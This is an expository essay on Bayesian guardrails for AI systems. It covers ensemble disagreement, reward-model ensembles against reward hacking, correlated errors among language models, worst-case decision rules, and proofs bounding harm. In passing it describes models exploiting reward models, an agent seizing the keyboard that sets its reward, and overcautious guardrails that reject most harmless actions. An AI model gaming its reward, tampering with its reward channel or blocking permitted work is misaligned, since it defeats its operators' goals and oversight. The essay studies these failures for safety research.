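If ensembles help because they loosely approximate a posterior over network weights, a better approximation should help more. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples weight settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The main run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions beat an ensemble of 50 networks on clean images, but it was the worst of the methods compared on corrupted images, both in accuracy and in the quality of its probabilities.

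Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained why Bayesian averaging can do badly when the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. On heavily pixelated pictures, the Bayesian average scored 44%, against 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way.

Their explanation starts from handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, and zero times any weight is zero, so the weights attached to those pixels never affect a prediction on the training data. The likelihood is then the same whatever value such a weight $w$ takes, and if the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $W'$, the posterior splits into two factors:

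$$P(w, W' \mid D) = P(w)\,P(W' \mid D)$$

The weight on a dead pixel, one that is zero in every training image, keeps its prior distribution however much data arrives. When a test image has noise in its corners, where the pixels were dead in training, each sampled network multiplies that noise by random weights and passes the result on. Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the effect, because the network's units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the single network it produces is unaffected by the noise. The same problem arises with any fixed linear relation between inputs in the training data, and a dead pixel is the simplest example.

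The single network did well, so the collection contained at least one good setting of the weights, and the true theory was not missing. The prior assigned too much probability to arbitrary behaviour that the data could not rule out. Performance improved when Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior to keep the weights behind that behaviour small.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), however, found that separate sampling runs from the 2021 experiment differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corruptions, which suggests that none of them had explored the whole posterior. The Bayesian average was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 at distinguishing pictures of house numbers from the categories it was trained on, against 0.85 for the ensemble. A specialised detector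 scored 0.99, so it is a better choice than either for someone who only needs to flag unfamiliar inputs.

### Training the members to disagree

Networks trained from different random seeds tend to share a preference for simple patterns. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can label all of them correctly from the background, and every network in an ensemble may do so.

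DivDis trains one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, and the heads must give statistically independent answers on unlabelled pictures from the new situation. The method requires independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always reverses another's answer disagrees with it completely while using exactly the same features. After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most (one picture of a cow in a desert can be enough), and the method keeps the head that gets them right.

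In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout the training data, DivDis with four labels from the new situation beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128 labels. This is the best evidence here that a collection of models can be deliberately trained to represent rival explanations. However, the method needs unlabelled examples of the new situation in advance, and there may be none for a plant that has never lost its coolant. The heads also have no posterior weights, so when two of them disagree, we can't tell how seriously to take either.

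### Reward models that share a mistake

The experiments so far took their unfamiliar inputs from a fixed test set. Such inputs are harder to handle when another system optimises against the ensemble, as a powerful agent might do against a guardrail. Reward models are the closest tested case. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong, and training makes these more common too, an effect called reward hacking.

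*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and others, proposed scoring each response with several reward models and either taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores differ. A later review of this work, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reports that these conservative rules substantially reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward models' training labels were noisy.

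Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on one summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

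Ensembles of five beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Models that share a pretrained base evidently share many of its errors. But even members with different pretraining seeds had some errors in common. Language models trained against these ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every member gave a good score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. Because the members agreed, a penalty for disagreement could not correct the score.

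*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but cannot eliminate it without further information about unfamiliar responses.

### Language models that err together

These ensembles consisted of fairly small networks built by one team. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors also overlap in a more varied group of more than 350 language models from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and architecture.

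Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to almost anyone. Shared errors still have worrying practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A guardrail that shares an agent's errors would approve them in the same way.

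A simple formula shows how much shared error costs. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents the hidden error of model $j$ as a common part $U$ plus an individual part $\xi_j$:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\,\xi_j$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. If numerical errors follow this pattern with variance one, the average of $m$ models has error variance

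$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}$$

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.3.

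The 0.77 correlation overstates the shared mistakes, however, because even perfect forecasters can have correlated errors. If two of them give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 points in the same direction. The paper's comparison with human forecasters is more informative. It gives a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for their errors, although that range comes from earlier work on other questions.

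Questions with fixed answers avoid this difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation. On one set of questions, pooling the 15 models' answers did not reduce their bias at all, though it would have cut it nearly fourfold if their errors had been independent. Repeated answers from a single model scattered independently around that model's average, so pooling them removed the scatter but not the model's bias.

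Voting does no better when the members share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as the group "knowing" the answer. This interpretation seems too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time.

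### What carries over to explicit theories

Disagreement between candidates is informative only if they differ on the cases that matter. T1 and T2 predict different outcomes if someone forces the valve open, and an engineer can see this by reading the two theories before anyone touches the valve. With two networks, the engineer would have to find an input on which their outputs differ. This is an advantage of explicit theories over weights, though nobody has yet shown it at the scale of a modern language model.

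As with the dead pixels, a world-model can contain rules about inputs the data never cover. A prior that favours short theories should suppress arbitrary rules of this kind, since each takes extra bits to state, but it also penalises rules that are warnings. For example, "opening the valve is safe" is shorter than "opening the valve is safe below 8 bar and bursts the pipe above it". If the plant has never run above 8 bar, both theories fit the logs equally well, so the weight on the warning depends only on the prior.

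Theories can still share an error that comes from whatever generates them. Suppose one network generates all the theories, but never one in which a pump fault causes both the falling pressure and the open valve. Two thousand draws would then include T1 and T2 in sensible proportions and no pump fault, much as repeated answers from one language model keep its bias. Using several language models to propose theories would help only to the extent that their blind spots differ, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they overlap heavily. Engineers should therefore check that the generator can produce a theory in which the action is harmful before they take agreement among the theories as reassurance. If no such theory has appeared, they should ask for one directly.

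## How should a decision be made when plausible explanations disagree?

The posterior keeps both T1 and T2, but that doesn't settle what to do about the valve. Suppose the plant's automatic controller proposes to force the valve open and then run the plant hotter, relying on the open valve to keep the pressure down. The probability of a burst pipe is 0.01 if T1 is true, because opening the valve relieves the pressure, and 0.6 if T2 is true, because it doesn't. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, rejects any action with an estimated harm probability above 0.05. T1's estimate is below that threshold and T2's is above it, so the verdict depends on how the guardrail combines them.

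### Four rules for one valve

Let $h_\tau(a)$ be the probability of harm from action $a$ under theory $\tau$, and let $C$ be the threshold. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of plausible theories, those with at least 1% of the posterior weight. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the valve, first with the logs alone and then after one rig trial in which the pressure fell.

| Rule | Condition | Weights 0.90/0.10 | Weights 0.964/0.036 |
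|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory $\hat\tau$ | permit if $h_{\hat\tau}(a) \le C$ | 0.01, permit | 0.01, permit |
| Average | permit if $\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(a) \le C$ | 0.069, reject | 0.031, permit |
| Worst plausible theory | permit if $\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} h_\tau(a) \le C$ | 0.6, reject | 0.6, reject |
| Ask when theories disagree | ask if $\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} h_\tau(a) \le C < \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} h_\tau(a)$ | ask | ask |

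The rule of acting on the most likely theory ignores the second most likely one. If the pressure on the rig had stayed steady, T2 would have a weight of 0.44, and the rule would still permit the action. The rule is acceptable only where mistakes do little harm.

Averaging is the right rule for someone who trusts the weights and wants the lowest expected loss. If acting gains $G$ and harm causes a loss of $L$, acting lowers expected loss when the probability of harm is below $G/L$. A threshold of 0.05 therefore implies that a burst pipe is twenty times as bad as the extra output is good. If the harm were a thousand times as bad as the gain, the threshold would be 0.001, and the guardrail would have to reject the action even if T1 were known to be true.

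The weights are a problem because T1's nine-to-one advantage came from the prior. An engineer who gave T1 and T2 equal priors would get an average of 0.305 from the logs and 0.158 after the rig trial. That engineer's guardrail would reject the action both times, on the same evidence.

The worst-plausible rule requires much less trust in the weights, because T2 only has to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues justify the rule with their committee analogy in the 2024 oracle paper. The member with the correct theory may be in the minority, but if even the most worried member accepts an action, the member with the correct theory must accept it too, provided that member is on the committee. The drawback is that a small change in weight near the cut-off can reverse the decision. T2 blocks the action at a weight of 1.1% but has no influence at 0.9%.

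Bengio described a compromise in his February 2024 post. In words, his rule is to refuse any action for which some plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. The test he wrote down multiplies each theory's weight by its harm probability and rejects the action if any product is too large:

$$\text{reject if } P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(a) > C \text{ for some } \tau$$

For T2 the product is 0.06 before the rig trial and 0.021 after it, so the trial changes the result of this test, just as it changes the result of averaging. The average is the sum of these products, so any action permitted under averaging is also permitted under this test at the same threshold. This test is as cautious as the verbal rule only with a much lower threshold.

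Asking is useful only if little is lost by waiting and the person who answers knows something that the posterior doesn't reflect. If the operators also believe T1 because of the same logs, their approval adds no new evidence.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

A guardrail judges one action at a time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built the worst-case rule into an agent that plans ahead. The agent is a reinforcement learner, which means that it chooses actions to collect reward. Its theories are world-models that predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It also has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

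1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
2. For each possible policy $\pi$ (a complete plan of what to do in every situation), it works out the expected future reward $V_\nu^\pi$ under each model $\nu$ in the set, and keeps the lowest figure.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

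$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and computes the value of acting as that mentor would in that world. If this beats the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how soon an agent stops considering a theory. After the single rig trial, T1 has a weight of 0.964, so an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would already have stopped considering T2. With $\beta = 0.99$, it would keep considering T2 until the pressure had fallen in two more trials.

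The safety proof depends on theories that the data cannot distinguish. For any event that has never happened, such as the plant's first burst pipe, a rich enough class of models contains one that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the pipe bursts, this model and the true one predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights can't change, just as more logs couldn't change the ratio between T1 and T2. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any plan that bursts the pipe has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

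Cohen and Hutter prove that, with at least the following probability, the agent never causes the event for the first time:

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c\,w}$$

Here $w$ is the prior weight of the true world and $c$ is the twin's weight relative to it. Nobody has to define the event in advance, or even know that it is bad. The only requirement is that detecting the event takes so little computation that the twin also fits within the limits on computing time and memory that define the class of models.

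However, the formula requires extreme caution. If the truth has a prior of 0.01 and the twin takes ten more bits to describe, $c$ is about 0.001, and a 99% guarantee requires $1 - \beta$ to be about one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial stretch of mentor-led actions would raise the weight of the truth. This helps with $w$ but doesn't change $c$, because only the event itself could separate the twin from the truth.

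The paper also proves that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent outperforms the mentor by eventually taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. There is no bound on how long any of this takes. The agent is practical to compute only with very simple classes of models, and the class has to include the true world.

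### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Rewards are a risky thing to maximise, and some tasks can do without them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its theories are models of the demonstrator. It keeps those whose posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of all the models ranked at or above them, so a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. For each action it takes the lowest probability that any model in this set $\Pi^\alpha$ gives, and it hands whatever probability is left over to the demonstrator:

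$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose one model of a plant operator assigns probability 0.7 to opening the valve and 0.3 to leaving it shut, while another assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator opens the valve with probability 0.4, leaves it shut with probability 0.3, and asks the operator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3. It would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and it would always ask if each gave a different action probability 1.

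Cohen and colleagues tried this on an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible models of her. Clients leave if their recommendations clearly stop following the right pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Most steps involve no client, so it is fairer to compare the requests with the roughly 12,300 recommendations in a run, of which she made about 4%.

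The proofs cover far more general settings than the travel agency, including environments that never restart after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues show that the sum of the cubed asking probabilities over the imitator's lifetime has a finite expected value, so requests for help become rarer. They also show that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays in the set. But the limit on that sum grows as $1/\alpha^3$. With the travel agency's $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it exceeds $10^{44}$, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence than the theorem does that the imitator stops asking soon enough to be useful, but the experiment was small and was set up so that the true model was on the list.

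### Instructions are evidence too

The pessimistic agent takes its reward as given, but what the reward measures can also be in doubt. In an informal example, Cohen and Hutter consider one model in which reward is whatever number somebody types at a certain keyboard and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. The models predict the same reward until somebody interferes with the keyboard, and an ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing it to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would assign that plan no more value than it has under the second model, which is presumably not much. Cohen and Hutter caution that this doesn't settle the matter.

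*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this kind of doubt into a method by treating the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives through the lava.

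Their model of Alice assumes that she is likelier to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would like in the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she writes for each kind of terrain, $w$ the weights she really intends, and $\tilde\phi$ the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in the training environment if it follows $\tilde w$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\lambda\, w^\top \tilde\phi)$$

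where a larger $\lambda$ means a more competent designer. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the intended weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior is the same as its prior. This is what happened to the weights behind dead pixels in Bayesian neural networks, where it ruined the predictions. Here it is useful, because it marks lava as something Alice's instructions don't cover.

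The robot still needs a decision rule, and averaging fails badly. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is zero, and the robot drives through as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with an average over reward functions is always the same as planning with the mean reward, so the uncertainty drops out. (*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up that infers the intended reward from several environments, plans with the mean anyway.) They had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and assume the worst one at every step $s_t$ of a path $\xi$:

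$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_t \min_i w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

This robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each terrain. It also coped when lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern in 50 raw measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. Behaviour planned from the classifier's labels is harder to match with the simple linear reward functions it considered. The robot therefore had to find a good match as well as work out how uncertain the reward was.

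The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, since rewards have no natural zero. If the designer sets one option's reward to zero in every sample, the robot picks that option unless another beats it in all of them.

The same reasoning applies to safety rules written in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a capable planner could exploit even a small ambiguity in such a rule. If the posterior includes every plausible reading of the rule, the system can refuse an action that only some readings forbid. Bengio proposes that the system infer the readings of "harm" from human culture as a whole, because a system trained on labelled examples could easily overfit them.

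Suppose a plant rule forbids coolant from leaving the site, and the controller proposes to vent steam. There is a 0.8 probability that the rule covers only liquid, which would allow venting, and a 0.2 probability that it also covers steam, which would forbid it. The most likely reading permits venting, but the average probability of breaking the rule is 0.2, so even the averaging guardrail rejects it. Rejecting actions that might break a rule works for prohibitions, because doing nothing satisfies every reading of them. It works less well for duties. If another rule requires keeping the pressure below 8 bar, and venting is the only way to do that, both venting and not venting break a rule under some plausible reading.

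### When caution leaves nothing to do

Adding a theory to the plausible set can make the worst-case rule stricter but never more lenient. If 20 plausible theories each wrongly classify one harmless action in ten as harmful, independently of each other, the rule permits only about 12% of harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues saw this in their 2024 tests, where the most cautious guardrails rejected almost everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava.

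Bengio is not very worried about false theories that predict harm, because they only make the AI somewhat less useful, whereas leaving out a true theory could lead to deaths. That seems right as long as the guardrail stays switched on, but if it blocks most harmless work at a plant, the operators have a strong reason to disconnect it.

The usual answer is to have the agent ask a mentor for help, as the 2024 oracle paper also suggests. Cohen and Hutter observe that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when a machine proposes it, even if that person would never have stumbled into it alone. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action rather than merely approve one. The mentor must be available whenever the agent gets stuck, which is plausible in a control room but much less so for thousands of agents working at machine speed.

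A second reply is to fall back on something safe. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system withholds its answer when an action looks too much more dangerous than abstaining, and that can trigger a safe default policy. The comparison uses log-odds. With $p_a$ for the harm probability if the system acts and $p_0$ if it abstains, it withholds when

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1 - p_a} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

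exceeds a threshold. If the plant is running quietly and abstaining carries a risk of 0.001, forcing the valve open at an average risk of 0.069 multiplies the odds of harm by about 74. If a heating fault means that leaving the valve alone carries a risk of 0.3, the same 0.069 cuts the odds to about a sixth, and the system should let the action through. A fixed threshold of 0.05 would have blocked it in both cases. The comparison doesn't create a safe option where none exists, and engineers still have to design the default for each setting, since stopping is safe for a chatbot and often dangerous for a car on a motorway.

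When a safe test exists, the best remedy is to gather more evidence. Two more falls on the rig would reduce the probability of T2 to about 0.4%, below the 1% cut-off, and the worst-plausible rule would then permit the action. If T2 is true, three falls in a row would still happen 2.7% of the time, so the engineers would be accepting that risk of dropping the correct theory.

There may be no safe way to test what follows an event that has never happened. The pessimistic agent's twin world matches the true world except that it predicts no reward after the event, so safe experience can't provide evidence against it. The mentor can rule it out by causing the event and then collecting a reward, but this means taking the risk that the agent refused.

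## Can harm under the true explanation be bounded without knowing which it is?

The worst-plausible rule protects the plant only while the true theory is on the list, and unlucky results from the test rig can remove it. In the 2024 oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues work out how often that can happen. They prove that a guardrail can put an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without identifying that theory. The proof requires that the true theory be among the candidates and that somebody know roughly how small its prior could be. The guardrail in the proof is very cautious because it lets some extremely implausible theories block an action.

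### A verifier that checks one action at a time

The paper follows a scheme from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which establishes how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

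In the oracle paper, the world model is the posterior over theories, the verifier is the guardrail, and the specification is a yes-or-no variable called harm, whose probability can differ from theory to theory. Developers don't have to write down a definition of harm, but they need data that carry information about it. The paper leaves producing such data to future work.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models run from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world). A learned posterior over causal theories is Level 2, because people can check whether it gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires experts to audit the theories fully. Verifiers run from Level 0 to Level 10, and strong guarantees start at Level 8. A Level 6 verifier would cover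 every input if it ran forever, while a Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

The oracle paper has two main bounds. The first resembles Level 6 because it holds only after an unknown amount of data. The second comes close to Level 9 if the guardrail has the exact posterior, but this bound can fail with a small probability.

Both bounds apply to a single action in a single situation. Bengio explains in his post on the paper that tests before deployment are only spot checks, which can reveal danger but can't rule it out. A system might also behave well because it recognises the test. A guardrail assesses each action when the system proposes it, so nobody has to anticipate every situation.

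### When the observations are independent

The first bound assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier ones. This assumption fits repeated trials on the rig but not minute-by-minute plant logs.

Under this assumption, the posterior weight of the true theory $\tau^*$ tends to 1 as data accumulate. The true theory must have a prior above zero, no two theories may give the same distribution over observations, and the theories must be countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each observation $Z$ then moves the log-odds towards the truth by an average of

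$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \tau^*}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(Z \mid \tau^*)}{P(Z \mid \tau)}\right] > 0$$

On the rig, the pressure falls with probability 0.9 under T1 and 0.3 under T2. If T2 is true, each trial raises the log odds of T2 over T1 by an average of $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.03$. T1 starts out nine times as probable as T2, a log-odds lead of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so T2 typically becomes the more probable theory within about three trials.

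The guardrail then selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(a)$$

It rejects the action if the cautious theory's harm probability, $h_{\tilde\tau}(a)$, exceeds the threshold $C$. It uses the product only to select that theory, whereas the test in Bengio's February 2024 post compared the product itself with the threshold.

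Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The proof takes one line. Once the true theory has the highest posterior weight,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(a) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(a) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(a)$$

The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior probability than the true one, $\tau^*$, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ maximizes the product $P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(a)$. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h_{\tilde\tau}(a) \ge h_{\tau^*}(a)$.

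The theorem's guarantee holds only after enough data, with no number for how much is enough. The engineers can't tell from their data whether they have enough, because that depends on which theory is true. Suppose T2 is true and the pressure happens to fall in the first two rig trials, which has a 9% chance. The weights of T1 and T2 are now about 0.988 and 0.012. Multiplying each weight by the theory's harm probability gives 0.0099 for T1 (harm probability 0.01) and 0.0073 for T2 (harm probability 0.6). The guardrail therefore selects T1 and reports a bound of 0.01, although the real probability of a burst pipe is 0.6. More trials would almost certainly correct the mistake, but the controller may have opened the valve by then.

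The first bound does not cover causal ambiguity, because the theorem excludes pairs of explanations that, like T1 and T2, give the same distribution over the plant logs. More logs cannot correct a prior that favours the wrong one. If the prior had favoured T1 by 99 to 1, the products would stay at 0.0099 and 0.006, and the guardrail would report 0.01 however many logs the plant collected, even if T2 were true.

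### How much weight the true theory can lose

An agent's observations are not independent, because what it learns changes what it does next. The second bound allows each of a theory's predictions to depend on all earlier observations, and it allows two theories to predict exactly the same data. Without independence, the posterior may not settle on the true theory. The true theory's posterior probability can fall by chance, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

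The argument follows the inverse of the true theory's weight, $W = 1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, which rises when the true theory loses ground. Suppose again that T2 is true, with a weight of 0.10 after the logs, so $W = 10$. One rig trial has two possible results:

- The pressure falls, with probability 0.3. The weight of T2 drops to 1/28, so $W = 28$.
- The pressure stays steady, with probability 0.7. The weight of T2 rises to 7/16, so $W = 16/7$.

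The expected value of $W$ after the trial is $0.3 \times 28 + 0.7 \times 16/7 = 8.4 + 1.6 = 10$, the same as its value before the trial.

This is no accident of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ multiplies $W$ by the posterior predictive probability of $z$ divided by the true theory's probability of $z$. To get the expected value, multiply by the true theory's probability of $z$ and add up over all $z$:

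$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = W_t \sum_{z:\,P(z \mid \tau^*) > 0} P(z \mid \tau^*)\,\frac{\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid \tau)}{P(z \mid \tau^*)} \;\le\; W_t$$

The true theory's probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of predictive probabilities that can't exceed one. The sum is less than one if other theories allow observations that the true theory rules out. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale.

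An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high a non-negative supermartingale can climb. The probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ gives the central result: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below

$$\delta \times P(\tau^*)$$

at any time, however long the data run. With T2 starting at 0.10 and $\delta = 0.05$, that minimum is 0.005. If T2 is true and the engineers continue the rig trials indefinitely, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.005 works out at about 3.4%, inside the promised 5%.

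Statisticians use the same fact to estimate unknown quantities. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to the ratio of prior to posterior at the quantity's true value. This gives a range of plausible values that remains valid however often someone checks the data.

The minimum can't be raised in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which only the first observation distinguishes two theories. The true theory gives a particular outcome probability $\delta$, the false theory predicts it with certainty, and both then predict coin tosses forever. If that outcome occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior (provided the prior was small) and stays there.

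### Turning the minimum weight into a bound on harm

The minimum weight gives a weak bound immediately. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, at all times and for all actions,

$$h_{\tau^*}(a) \le \sup_\tau \frac{P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(a)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

The right-hand side is the largest value over all theories, so it is at least the true theory's value. That value is at least $h_{\tau^*}(a)$, because the true theory's current weight is at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For the valve after the logs, T2's product is 0.06, and dividing by 0.005 gives 12. A bound of 12 on a probability is useless, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. The bound still gives a threshold for the February 2024 test. To certify that an action's harm probability is at most 0.05, every product would have to be at most $0.05 \times 0.005 = 0.00025$.

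For the stronger bound, the guardrail filters its theories as Cohen's imitator filtered its models of the demonstrator. With the theories ranked $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ by posterior weight, it keeps the set

$$\mathcal{T}^\alpha = \Big\{\tau_n : P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)\Big\}$$

The set always contains the likeliest theory, and for any $\alpha$ above zero it is finite even if the full list is not. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory is in the set at all times, because its weight stays above $\alpha$ and the sum never exceeds one. It follows that

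$$h_{\tau^*}(a) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^\alpha} h_\tau(a)$$

This is the worst-plausible rule with a proof. The proof also applies to a plain cut-off on posterior weight. If T2 is true and has a prior weight of 0.10, a 1% cut-off wrongly drops it with probability at most $0.01/0.10$, or 10%.

The approach requires no minimum amount of data. Bengio stresses that it needs unlimited computing power to reach the exact posterior, but not unlimited data, so he hopes that safety will improve as computers do.

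Over $n$ actions, the total probability of harm is at most $\delta + nC$. The threshold $C$ is the harm probability allowed for each action, so it is multiplied by the number of actions. The probability $\delta$ is added only once because it covers the chance that the data are misleading at any point in the guardrail's life. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 0.05$, the limit reaches 1 after 19 actions, so a controller that acts thousands of times needs a far lower $C$ than the 0.05 in the valve example.

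### The price of a small prior

The cut-off $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of a theory that nobody has identified. Suppose the true theory takes 20 bits to describe, so that its prior is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. With $\delta = 0.05$,

$$\alpha < 0.05 \times 2^{-20} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

Any theory with a posterior weight above about one in 21 million can then block an action. If the likeliest theory has half the total weight, the set can contain up to about 14.5 million theories. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a theory that takes 1,000 bits would require $\alpha$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$.

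So the engineers need an upper limit on the length of the true theory's description, but they don't need to know which theory it is. If they set that limit too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and they may not be able to detect the mistake from the data.

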